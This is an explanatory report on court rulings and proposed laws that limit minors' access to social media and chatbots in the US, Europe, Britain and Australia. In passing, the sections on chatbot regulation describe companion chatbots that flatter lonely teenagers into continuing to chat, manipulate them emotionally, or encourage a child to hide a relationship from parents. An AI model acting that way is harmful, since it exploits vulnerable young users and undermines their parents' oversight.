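Ohio requires covered platforms to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before making any contract with a child under 16. If the parent does not consent, the platform must deny the child access. Penalties start at up to $1,000 a day and can reach $10,000 a day. A trial judge permanently blocked the law in April 2025, after both sides agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which they can demand evidence from each other.

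On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision by two votes to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, 2026). The three judges each wrote an opinion, and the two in the majority gave different reasons for ruling against NetChoice on the First Amendment.

Judge Eric Clay found that the law burdened the platforms' own speech because it would shrink the audience for the feeds they curate. Ohio had asked for rational basis review, arguing that it was only regulating contracts. Clay answered that the Supreme Court, in *Paxton*, had reserved that test for laws that do not touch fundamental rights at all. He also found the law content-based. It lets officials consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether the site can expect children to use it, and it exempts sites where users only comment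 on stories from established news outlets.

Clay then held that the law survived strict scrutiny, which few laws do. He distinguished *Brown*, where California had restricted one kind of content, because Ohio's concern was unsupervised use, whatever the child was looking at. He thought that involving parents would in itself reduce the harm, and that asking for their consent was only "a marginal burden".

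He also considered Ohio's evidence stronger than California's, and on the whole it was. In a longitudinal study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health. Another study used Facebook's gradual spread across colleges, where its arrival was associated with a 9% rise in depression and a 12% rise in anxiety over the baseline. In a randomized trial, people who gave up a platform for four weeks felt better.

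But the Facebook study was about college students, and the people in the trial were adults and young adults, so the studies that came closest to showing cause and effect did not concern the children covered by Ohio's law. In his 2023 advisory, on which Ohio relied heavily, the Surgeon General conceded that most of the research was correlational. Clay was also lenient about the burden of proof. Under strict scrutiny the state has to justify its law, but he counted it against NetChoice that it had offered no evidence of other media having the same effects.

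Clay did write that parental consent will not always be a narrow enough means, and that he was not endorsing a state's power to "censor information about American history or medical services". A law that required a parent's consent before a chatbot could answer a 15-year-old's question about contraception would seem to go past the limit he set.

Judge Alice Batchelder voted against NetChoice without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment, though she doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test. She thought NetChoice had too little evidence for its facial challenge. The Supreme Court had stressed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation, that the First Amendment analysis can differ even within a single platform, because a curated feed may be the platform's own expression while its direct-message service is not. After *Moody*, the trial judge asked whether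 the parties wanted to add evidence. NetChoice, which had litigated that case, replied that the record was sufficient, and Batchelder held it to that answer.

NetChoice's position was harder because both judges had ruled that it could not assert minors' rights. Ohio's law affects minors in much the same way on every site, keeping them out until a parent agrees. But its effect on the companies' own speech varies by service, so NetChoice needed a more detailed record to win on that basis.

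Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He would have let NetChoice argue for its members' young users. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it. A parent consents once, and the child can use the site without further supervision. Ritz could not see how this would prevent lost sleep or bullying. He doubted that a company could tell whether the adult calling its consent line was the parent. He also objected that the law covered sites without the harmful features, and that Ohio could have banned the contract terms it found objectionable instead of keeping children out.

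Ritz is more persuasive on whether the remedy fits the harm. Ohio's main worry is prolonged use, but its law regulates signing up. Ritz overstated the point slightly, because parents must be able to withdraw their consent later. Clay may be right that parents who have been asked for consent will pay more attention afterward, but he cited no study showing that they do.

News coverage made the ruling sound more decisive than it was. ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the panel had found the law "not unconstitutional", but only Clay reached that conclusion about the First Amendment. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the outcome an unusual setback for NetChoice.

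*Yost* also gives little support to age checks. Ohio's lawyer told the trial court that the law was a "self-reporting statute", so a company would not have to check whether a child had lied about being over 16. Because an adult could join by stating an age, none of the three judges had to decide whether a state may make every adult prove their age to use a general service.

The ruling has not taken effect. The appeals court refused in August to reconsider it, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). Under an August 17 order in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the trial court's block on the law remains while NetChoice petitions the Supreme Court, unless it misses the filing deadline. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported on October 23 that NetChoice had previewed its petition in a new filing, which argued that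 the law restricts "massive quantities of constitutionally protected speech".

### What the Supreme Court has declined to block

The Supreme Court has twice let a state enforce a law of this kind while lower courts were still considering it. In *NetChoice v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit stayed the injunction against Mississippi's law in July 2025 in a one-sentence order without reasons. In August, the Supreme Court refused NetChoice's request to undo the stay, also without explanation.

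Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal but wrote separately that the Mississippi law would "likely violate" the First Amendment rights of NetChoice's members. He thought NetChoice had shown it was likely to win but had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. Kavanaugh had joined the majority in *Paxton* that June and cited the decision in his statement. So at least one justice who accepted age checks for pornography sites did not think they justified Mississippi's restrictions on social media. He wrote only for himself, and the other justices may disagree.

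In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce its App Store Accountability Act while lawsuits against it continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). The law applies to app downloads, so it covers far more than social media. A 15-year-old would probably need a parent's permission to download a chatbot app, even a homework tutor. But because the law works through app stores, it may not stop the same teenager from opening the chatbot in a web browser.

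Neither order amounts to approval of the law. Kavanaugh's statement shows that a justice can expect a state to lose and still let it enforce its law in the meantime. Interim orders still have practical consequences. A teenager whose parent refuses consent loses access while the case continues, which may take years, and a company that has built an age-checking system may keep it even if the state eventually loses.

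### California's design code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act covers online services that children are likely to use, which could easily include a general chatbot. It requires businesses to estimate users' ages and to give children the most protective privacy settings by default. NetChoice won an injunction from a trial judge that blocked the whole act. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, narrowed that injunction in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (opinion by Smith, 2026).

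NetChoice had a problem similar to the one in Ohio. Deciding whether children are likely to use a service may require looking at its content, but the act can also apply for other reasons. The judges thought the definition might be content-based for some services and not for others, and they lacked enough information to weigh the two groups. The challenge to the age-estimation rule also fell short of the standard for a facial challenge, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

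The court kept the block on the act's restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make. It found these restrictions probably too vague for a business to know what they prohibited. It sent the rest of the case back to the trial judge. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), thought the act might remain unenforced for some time, because California had agreed not to enforce it during an earlier round of the litigation.

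The Ninth Circuit held only that NetChoice's facial challenge had not yet succeeded, not that a state may require age estimation on general services.

### Definitions, design, ages and harmless material

The legislature's definition of a covered service often determines the level of scrutiny. Exempting news or sports sites is the surest way to make a law content-based, so a state that exempted tutoring or news chatbots from a chatbot law could repeat Mississippi's mistake. A Louisiana trial judge thought that singling out sites for social interaction also makes a law content-based, but the Eleventh Circuit disagreed. Another California law covers services that personalize their feeds, whether or not they are social media, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit found that definition content-neutral. Ohio's law would not cover an ordinary chatbot, because it applies only where users can interact with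 one another.

States also do better when they regulate design features rather than topics, but the two can be hard to separate. Clay observed that platforms exercise editorial judgment partly through the algorithms that seem to harm children. The problem may be greater for chatbots, because a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager into staying does so through its words, while a law can describe infinite scrolling without mentioning what a post says.

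A law's age limit affects how well it fits its purpose. The Eleventh Circuit counted it in Florida's favor that its law did not cover older teenagers, while Mississippi's law applied until 18. This is consistent with Powell's remark in *Erznoznik* that a minor's age affects the ability to choose independently. But a lower limit does not guarantee that a law will be upheld, since the trial judge ruled against Louisiana's law even though it stopped at 16.

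Courts also look at what minors can still see and do. Florida could say that its law left children some access to social media, but Mississippi could not. The Congressional Research Service suggests that any law Congress writes preserve minors' access to material that is unlikely to harm them. For a chatbot, this favors restricting particular kinds of answers over closing the whole service. If a state barred a 15-year-old from the chatbot until a parent agreed, it would block answers about contraception and replies to messages about suicide along with explicit stories. A law that required proof of age only for explicit stories would have much stronger support in *Paxton*, and adults could ask about everything else without showing identification.

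## How do courts outside the United States strike the balance?

European courts rarely begin by asking whether speech belongs to a protected category. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. It then lists the purposes for which a state may restrict that freedom, among them protecting health, morals and the rights of others. Judges use the same method, called proportionality review, for a ban on violent stories as for a ban on explicit ones. The government has to show four things:

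1. The restriction has a basis in law.
2. It pursues a legitimate aim, meaning one on the list.
3. It is necessary in a democratic society because it answers a "pressing social need".
4. It strikes a fair balance, so that the burden on speech is in proportion to the aim.

In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights explained that "necessary" demands less than "indispensable" but more than "reasonable" or "desirable". A milder alternative counts against the government but doesn't automatically defeat the restriction, whereas under American strict scrutiny it would.

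The judges also leave national authorities some latitude, which they call the margin of appreciation. They reasoned in *Handyside* that Europe has no uniform conception of morals and that national officials know their own societies better than an international court does. The margin is wide for questions of morals and narrow for differences in treatment based on sexual orientation. European lawyers argue over how wide it should be much as American lawyers argue over which level of scrutiny applies.

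The choice of method could change the result for the violent story in the running example. California lost in *Brown* largely because violence is not one of the categories of unprotected speech. A European government could argue directly that keeping such stories from minors protects their health or morals, though it would still need good reasons to support that claim.

### A schoolbook with advice on sex

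In 1971, Richard Handyside, a London publisher, brought out an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference work by two Danish authors for schoolchildren aged 12 and over. Of its 208 pages, 26 dealt with sex, including contraception, abortion and pornography. Police seized about 1,200 copies but missed some 18,800. A magistrate convicted Handyside under a law against material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, fined him a total of £50 and ordered the police to destroy the seized books.

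The English appeal court heard 16 experts, who disagreed. It objected most to a few passages. One told readers not to feel guilty about things they thought right, such as smoking pot or sleeping with a boyfriend or girlfriend, without mentioning there that either might be illegal. Another suggested that they might get good ideas from pornography.

The court conceded that much of the book was useful. It called the information about contraceptives "very relevant and desirable", but thought the authors had spoiled it by urging pupils to campaign for a contraceptive vending machine in every school. It also praised the pages on homosexuality as factual and compassionate, but saw a "very real danger" that children would conclude that a homosexual relationship was something permanent.

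The European Court of Human Rights upheld Handyside's conviction and the seizure of the book by 13 votes to one. The judgment is famous for saying that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But the judges held that the English court was entitled to think the book would harm the morals of many of its readers, because it was aimed at children at a critical stage of development.

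Handyside noted that the book circulated freely in most of Western Europe and that British shops openly displayed hard-core pornography. The judges answered that each country may set its own standards, and that he had not shown that the pornography, like his book, was aimed at children. One member of the European Commission of Human Rights, which had examined the case first, suggested that Britain could have just restricted sales. The judges replied that it would make little sense to limit a children's book to adults.

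That reply is sound, but it leaves out the parents and teachers who might have wanted the book for the children in their care. American law would probably have protected Handyside better, because a book of mostly factual advice could hardly count as obscene for minors. However, the European judges required about as little proof of harm as Brennan had in *Ginsberg*.

### Fairy tales with a warning label

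In 2013 a public university in Lithuania published *Amber Heart*, six fairy tales that Neringa Dangvydė Macatė wrote for children of nine and ten. In one, a prince marries a tailor, and in another a princess marries a shoemaker's daughter. After a newspaper article and a letter from eight members of parliament, the university withdrew the book from shops for a year. It then put the remaining copies back on sale with a label warning that they could harm children under 14. An official inspectorate had found that the two tales encouraged a concept of marriage different from the one in Lithuania's constitution.

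In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights case, the government argued that the dispute was only about whether children should start reading the book at nine or at 14. The book's age labels were advisory, and several libraries had ignored them. Macatė died in 2020, and her mother continued the case.

The judges thought the labels still restricted speech. Parents could be expected to trust an official warning, especially one that Lithuania also used for violence, explicit sex and the promotion of self-harm. Few 14-year-olds still want fairy tales, so the label discouraged nearly the whole intended audience. The label could also deter other authors. By this reasoning, a law requiring chatbots to attach a warning to certain answers for minors would need a justification even if it blocked no answers.

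In its defence, the government argued that one tale was too sexually explicit for children, citing a passage in which the two women sleep in each other's arms after their wedding. The judges saw nothing explicit in it. The government also argued that the book belittled relationships between men and women, but the judges found no support for that in the text.

The judges looked instead at how parliament had written the law. An earlier version restricted information that promoted "homosexual, bisexual or polygamous relations". After criticism from abroad, legislators replaced those words with a phrase about family values that was meant to have the same effect. Every known use of the provision had concerned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people. The judges concluded that the law's real aim was to keep children from seeing same-sex relationships presented as equivalent to others, and that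 no state may pursue that aim under Article 10. Lithuania therefore lost at the second step, and its latitude to judge what was necessary did not change the result.

### From *Handyside* to *Macatė*

*Macatė* did not overrule *Handyside*. The judges cited the earlier case as a justified limit on material that encouraged children toward harmful or criminal acts, and still accepted that children are more easily influenced than adults. But they examined the state's case much more closely. In 1976 it made no difference that most other European countries allowed the schoolbook. In 2023 the judges noted that many countries taught children about same-sex relationships and that only one other state's laws explicitly restricted such information. They also relied on the lack of any scientific evidence that merely mentioning homosexuality harms children, whereas the judges in *Handyside* had accepted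 the English court's view of the harm without requiring any.

The English court worried that readers might think a homosexual relationship could last, a concern that would be very hard to defend after *Macatė*. Handyside's revised edition, which the authorities took no action against, contained the statement that homosexual tendencies were often temporary.

Five of the 17 judges in *Macatė* would also have found that Lithuania had discriminated on grounds of sexual orientation. In their view, restricting a book because it carries a favorable message about a minority is discrimination, whatever the author's orientation.

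A law that let chatbots tell a 15-year-old about a prince who marries a princess, but not about one who marries a tailor, would almost certainly fail at the European Court of Human Rights. A ban on explicit stories that applied equally to all couples would not have this problem. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a neutral ban on sexual content enforced with filters that treat the word "gay" as sexual. The judges in *Macatė* examined how officials had used the law as well as its wording, so a pattern of such errors could count against a government.

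The Convention does not directly bind private companies, only states. But Lithuania could not avoid responsibility by saying that the university, a public body, had acted on its own initiative, because legislation and pressure from officials had led to the decision. If a statute requires a company to block such stories, the state has to justify the blocking.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, is separate from the Strasbourg court but reached a similar conclusion about a Hungarian law in April 2026. The 2021 law restricted minors' access to content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Values of the European Union* (2026), member states have latitude to define what may impair minors' development, but they may not use it to discriminate. Hungary had assumed that any such portrayal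 was harmful, whatever its specific content. The judges added that a state can protect minors from unsuitable programs without singling out a sexual orientation.

### Which country may order an age check?

France requires pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults. Two Czech companies challenged the rule, relying on an EU principle that an online service is subject to the law of the country where it is established. The French court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice how that principle applied.

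According to the press release *Information society services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on June 16, 2026, that France may impose age checks on sites based elsewhere in the EU only under certain conditions. The measures must target specific services that actually endanger minors. Except in urgent cases, France must first ask the site's home country to deal with the problem and then notify that country and the European Commission. The judges thought the French measures appeared proportionate but left the French court to decide whether they met all the conditions.

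Like *Paxton*, this ruling helps governments that want age checks. But the European judges were mainly deciding which country may regulate a site, while the US justices argued about how much a state may burden adults. The European judges also treated the protection of minors as an accepted ground for restricting services across borders, so France did not have to show that the material was obscene.

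### A British challenge that came too early

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places its heaviest duties on "Category 1" services, a category meant for services where users' posts can spread quickly and widely. These services must let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, feared that the government's definition of the category was broad enough to include the encyclopedia, and it sued together with an anonymous volunteer editor.

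The duty concerns proof of identity rather than age, but it raises the same worry about anonymity. The editor described threats against Wikipedia administrators and feared that a data leak would expose those who verified their identity. Articles also have many contributors, so removing unverified editors' work would leave many articles making no sense. To stay out of the category, Wikipedia might have had to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers.

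In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Mr Justice Johnson of the High Court of Justice accepted this evidence but dismissed the claim. Only a victim of a rights violation can sue under Britain's Human Rights Act. Wikimedia could not show that the rules affected it, because it had chosen not to argue that Wikipedia was in Category 1, hoping that Ofcom, the communications regulator, would decide it was not. NetChoice's choices about how to argue its case hurt it in a similar way in Ohio.

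Johnson thought that Wikipedia might be able to comply without great damage, for example by showing readers who chose the filter only pages whose editors had all verified their identity. But he stressed that his ruling did not give the government "a green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia, and that any rule that did so would have to be proportionate under Article 10. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) reports that Ofcom published its register of categorized services on July 10, 2026, a year later than planned, so challenges to particular decisions can now rest on actual effects.

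Ofcom has meanwhile been enforcing the Online Safety Act's age-check rules against pornography sites. In February 2026 it fined one company £1.4 million for lacking effective checks and for its handling of a request for information, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026). Linklaters is a law firm that represents Meta in a separate case about the Act.

### Australia's under-16 law

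Since late 2025, Australia has required ten social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Unlike Ohio's law, the Australian law does not let parents consent to an account.

Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, have challenged the law in Australia's highest court. Australia's constitution has no general guarantee of free speech, but the court has long held that it implies a freedom of political communication, because voters need to discuss politics to choose a government. This freedom limits what parliament may enact and is not a personal right. A law that burdens it must serve a legitimate purpose by proportionate means. The test resembles the European one, but the freedom covers a narrower range of speech. The freedom would help a 15-year-old who wants to discuss an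 election far more than one who wants an explicit story.

The judges heard both cases on November 3 and 4, 2026. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) reported that the government defended it as a "modest" measure to reduce harm. If the judges uphold the law, Reddit wants them to rule that its site falls outside the definition, according to AAP's *Reddit calls on High Court to slip social media ban*.

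The Australian litigation also raises the question of who may speak for minors. Two 15-year-olds were originally plaintiffs alongside the Digital Freedom Project but left the case because they might have had to pay legal costs if it failed, as McGuirk reported in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). One of them, Noah Jones, who has since turned 16, told reporters that the government wanted more control over what young people see because "they will be voters", which is close to Posner's argument about arcade games. The High Court of Australia's case page for *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia & Ors* lists the group's standing among the issues. The judges had not ruled by early December 2026.

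Evidence that the law works poorly could affect whether courts find it proportionate. *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, mentions studies suggesting that 85% of children get around the ban. The government said in June that it was considering stricter rules. A law that achieves little is harder to justify, but a legislature may answer that the law needs better enforcement.

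### Which rules reach chatbots

Australia's under-16 law covers platforms where users interact with one another, so it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot. The country regulates chatbots through separate industry codes, which its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered in September 2025. The codes took effect in March 2026. They require companies whose chatbots could produce sexual material or material encouraging self-harm to keep it from minors, and to check ages where the risk is high. In the running example, the 35-year-old may have to prove their age to get the explicit story, but both users can ask about contraception. This is narrower than an age limit on the whole chatbot and avoids most of Reddit's objections.

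Britain's Act covers only some chatbots. Linklaters explains that it excludes those that let users talk only to the chatbot, do not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone version of the chatbot Grok over illegal images, although it did investigate the social network X, where Grok was also available. The Act's definition of pornography also excludes text-only content, so its age-check duty would not apply to a purely written explicit story.

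A law passed in April 2026 allows ministers to bring more chatbots under the Act. In June the government announced a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots that simulate sexual relationships, with similar restrictions for chatbots more widely. It also plans to bar under-16s from social media from spring 2027. Linklaters cites Ofcom as saying that there are fewer reliable ways to check whether someone is under 16 than whether they are under 18. An age limit of 18 for companion chatbots would therefore be easier to enforce than one of 16, but it would also exclude older teenagers, who have the strongest claim to choose for themselves.

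The French rules apply to pornography sites, so they would not ordinarily cover a general-purpose chatbot. The EU's AI Act does apply to chatbots, and it prohibits AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways that distort people's behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. That prohibition could cover a companion chatbot that manipulates a lonely 15-year-old into continuing to chat, on any topic.

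## Which legal limits on chatbots for minors would courts uphold?

American courts developed their free speech rules for words and pictures made by people, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects answers that a chatbot composes. If it protects them, a ban on violent chatbot stories for minors would have to pass strict scrutiny, the test that California's law on violent video games failed. If it does not, a legislature would need only a rational reason for the ban, and by the same logic it could dictate what chatbots tell voters about an election.

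### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

The user's rights may be enough to protect a chatbot's answer. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases this argument on a line of decisions about the right to receive information. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of an American who wanted to read a foreign magazine. Publishers abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a reader's right can apparently protect a text whose source has none. But people wrote that magazine, unlike a chatbot's answer, and Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes treated the right to hear as only a complement to a speaker's right to speak.

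The argument is weaker for a 15-year-old. In a 1982 case about a New York school board that removed books from its libraries, four justices endorsed the students' right to receive ideas, one short of a majority. Judges also disagree about whether a company may assert its young users' rights, and two of the judges in the Ohio case refused to allow it.

The company may also have speech rights. Texas and Florida passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. In the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed under its own content standards, even though other people write the posts. Her list of posts that Facebook and YouTube disfavor included those that encourage teenagers to kill or injure themselves.

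Barthold argues that chatbot developers make comparable choices when they select training data and decide what the model should refuse to write. When Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google for the slant, and the company soon corrected it.

Kagan's opinion did not address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, thought the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts promoting a candidate, even when an algorithm they wrote does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what is hateful. She left open whether any human being has made an expressive choice in that case.

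A single chatbot can resemble both of Barrett's examples. A developer that trains its model to refuse to write explicit stories for teenagers has made a choice, which the model carries out. But nobody at the company chose the sentence that a companion chatbot writes after weeks of conversation. Courts may therefore protect a developer's content rules more readily than an individual reply, although a user's right to receive information could cover both.

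### What *Garcia* decided

Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, was one of the first to consider the question. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI, and sent his last message to one modeled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia's claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters said, as it protects dialogue in video games.

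On May 21, 2025, Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) are speech. The company had to show how the app resembled protected media, not just say that it did.

Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output is speech. Goldman, a law professor, points out in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she added the words "at this stage". Courthouse News overstated her ruling when it reported that she had found language models were not speech. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote, according to a news report republished by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. The company could therefore have raised the First Amendment again later.

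A defendant cannot automatically appeal such a ruling right away, according to FIRE's case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, so no higher court had to review it at that point. The case later settled, so it did not establish whether a chatbot's output is speech, and other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

### The case for protection and the case for regulation

*AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that chatbots have much weaker First Amendment protection than social media. Thayer reasons that people use social media to debate politics with their neighbors and petition their representatives, while a chatbot only answers one user's prompts, much like an interactive search engine. He cites Justice Kagan's remark about feeds driven by users' behavior as support.

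However, Kagan left that question open, and she was describing feeds that have no content standards, while the large general-purpose chatbots have many. Her remark better fits a companion app that gives each user whatever keeps the conversation going. The right to receive information also doesn't depend on there being a public debate, since the man who won the 1965 case was seeking only to receive and read his own mail.

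Barthold also goes too far in places. He dismisses *Paxton* as irrelevant because a chatbot's answers "are not pornography", but a chatbot can write pornography, and he later accepts that a state may keep minors out of erotic exchanges. He is more convincing against the claim that a chatbot is a product and a state can therefore regulate it for safety like any other, since a book is also a product and a disturbing message does not make it defective.

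Thayer answers that no librarian encourages a child to fall in love with her and hide it from the parents. That is a real difference between librarians and chatbots, and it may explain why so many legislators want to act. But the difference is in what the chatbot says and how the child responds, and *Brown* required California to prove that kind of effect.

The two authors disagree less about what legislators should write. Thayer advises them to avoid content-based restrictions and instead require accounts, age checks, parental oversight and disclosures. He compares accounts to the fence that the law expects around a swimming pool because the owner knows the pool will attract children. He also plays down the loss of anonymity, arguing that a user who talks only to a machine need not fear ostracism. That overlooks the company's records, since a teenager asking about contraception may worry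 about who could read the conversation later.

Thayer concedes that legislators who rely on *Paxton* must first identify an existing power that the age check would enforce. He suggests the power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices. But the age check in *Paxton* enforced Texas's existing power to keep the material itself from minors. A power to punish deception less clearly includes checking the age of everyone who uses a chatbot, even for help with algebra.

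### Rulings since *Garcia*

Later rulings on social media differ. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block the state's law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge treated a minor's personalized feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests, not as speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects to protecting a platform's decision to block a post without also protecting its decision to recommend one.

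A state could try the same argument against a chatbot that repeats a lonely teenager's views back in warmer words. But developers usually set limits on what their chatbots write, and those limits look more like the moderation that courts have protected. Masnick of Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the trial judge in the Florida half of *Moody* again treated content moderation as protected but sent the case to trial.

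A more direct test may come from Minnesota. xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block a state law against "nudification" tools, which alter pictures to make the people in them appear undressed. Masnick and Gellis collect Techdirt's coverage of the suit, including a July 2026 article that calls the tools bad and the law far too broad. The case concerns image tools and users of all ages, but xAI is asking a court to apply the First Amendment to limits on what an AI system may produce.

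### Talk as treatment

A legislature might try to avoid the First Amendment by classifying a chatbot's replies as something other than speech. Colorado tried this with licensed counselors when it banned them from practicing conversion therapy, defined as any attempt to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who used only conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts considered the law a regulation of treatment and applied rational basis review.

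In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles only spoke, and that Colorado could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it therapy. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let Chiles help a gay teenager accept being gay but not help one who wanted to change. Gorsuch wrote that governments must nearly always avoid this kind of discrimination, and the Court did not apply a more lenient test because Colorado aimed to protect minors.

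*Chiles* concerned a human speaker, so it does not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech. If the output is speech, a state will struggle to avoid scrutiny by calling a supportive conversation a treatment or a product feature. Utah's law on therapy-like chatbots takes a safer approach, because it mostly requires disclosures and data protection. Barthold fears that even these duties will lead companies to make their chatbots refuse to talk about feelings.

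Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting what counselors say without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, would have let states regulate treatment even when it consists of talk. So at least three justices may accept some viewpoint-neutral limits on therapeutic conversation, though a state would need two more for a majority.

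### What legislators have proposed

Chatbot laws and bills make very different demands. The table gives the main ones in five of them.

| Law or bill | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Enacted in 2025 | Companion chatbots must refer suicidal users to crisis services and periodically urge minors to take a break |
| GUARD Act, as Senator Josh Hawley proposed to rewrite it | Federal proposal, 2026 | No AI companions for minors, age checks for companion accounts, and notices on all general chatbots |
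| SAFE BOTs Act | Federal bill, introduced in 2025 | Crisis referrals and break reminders for minors |
| Michigan SB 760 | Introduced in 2025 | Chatbots that minors use must not be foreseeably capable of a list of harms, from erotic exchanges to excessive validation |
| Florida SB 482 | Died in the 2026 regular session | A parent's consent for companion chatbots, and an hourly notice that the chatbot is not human |

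Washington, Oregon and Idaho enacted chatbot laws in 2026, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill called the KIDS Act. A court can strike down one part of a law and leave the rest in force, so it makes more sense to assess each kind of requirement separately than each law as a whole.

### Bans on companion chatbots

Hawley's text for the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would ban minors only from "AI companions", which are chatbots that simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction. To count, a chatbot must also show lasting affection for the user, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

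Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user was verified as an adult. Typing a birthdate would not be enough, and companies would have to check again periodically. They would have to exclude all minors, even 17-year-olds with their parents' approval. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

This definition looks content-based, because an official has to read a chatbot's replies to see whether they suggest affection. The government could cite the Eleventh Circuit's view that Florida's social media law targeted a form of expression and not a subject, but affection, unlike infinite scrolling, is part of what a companion chatbot says.

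Thayer expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny if a law covers all chatbots equally. Covering them all would fix the definition but make the law much broader. Hawley's narrower text restricts less speech but probably has to pass strict scrutiny.

The bill would struggle to survive a court challenge. It cites no studies for its findings that companions manipulate emotions and exploit minors' vulnerabilities, and *Brown* requires proof of harm. Barthold notes that teenagers may also use companions for harmless role-play or religious discussion. A court would ask why parental controls, or a ban on particular harmful replies, would not be enough.

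The ban also lacks the parental involvement that saved Ohio's law in the view of Judge Clay, who thought it was itself a remedy. Florida's SB 482 required a parent's consent, so it would have stood a better chance with a judge who agreed with Clay, but it would still have faced Scalia's objection to parental-consent laws.

### Bans on sexual exchanges

A rule against sexual exchanges with minors has firmer support, because *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* let states keep minors from material that is obscene for them. Hawley's text would fine companies that offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it "erotically describes" sexually explicit conduct to minors. The word "erotically" excludes a plain explanation of how pregnancy happens. But the offense has no exception for works of serious value, so it might cover a frank scene in a coming-of-age story that is not obscene for a 17-year-old.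 A court could refuse to enforce the ban against such a story but uphold the rest of it.

The requirement of knowledge or recklessness helps the bill's chances in court. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require him to know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a seller liable for every page would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. A chatbot developer is even less able to read every reply in advance. If it were liable for each one, it would probably block far more than the law required, for adults as well as minors.

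Barthold opposes most of these bills but accepts an age check for sexual material, done when a user requests it rather than before they can use the service.

### Suicide and self-harm

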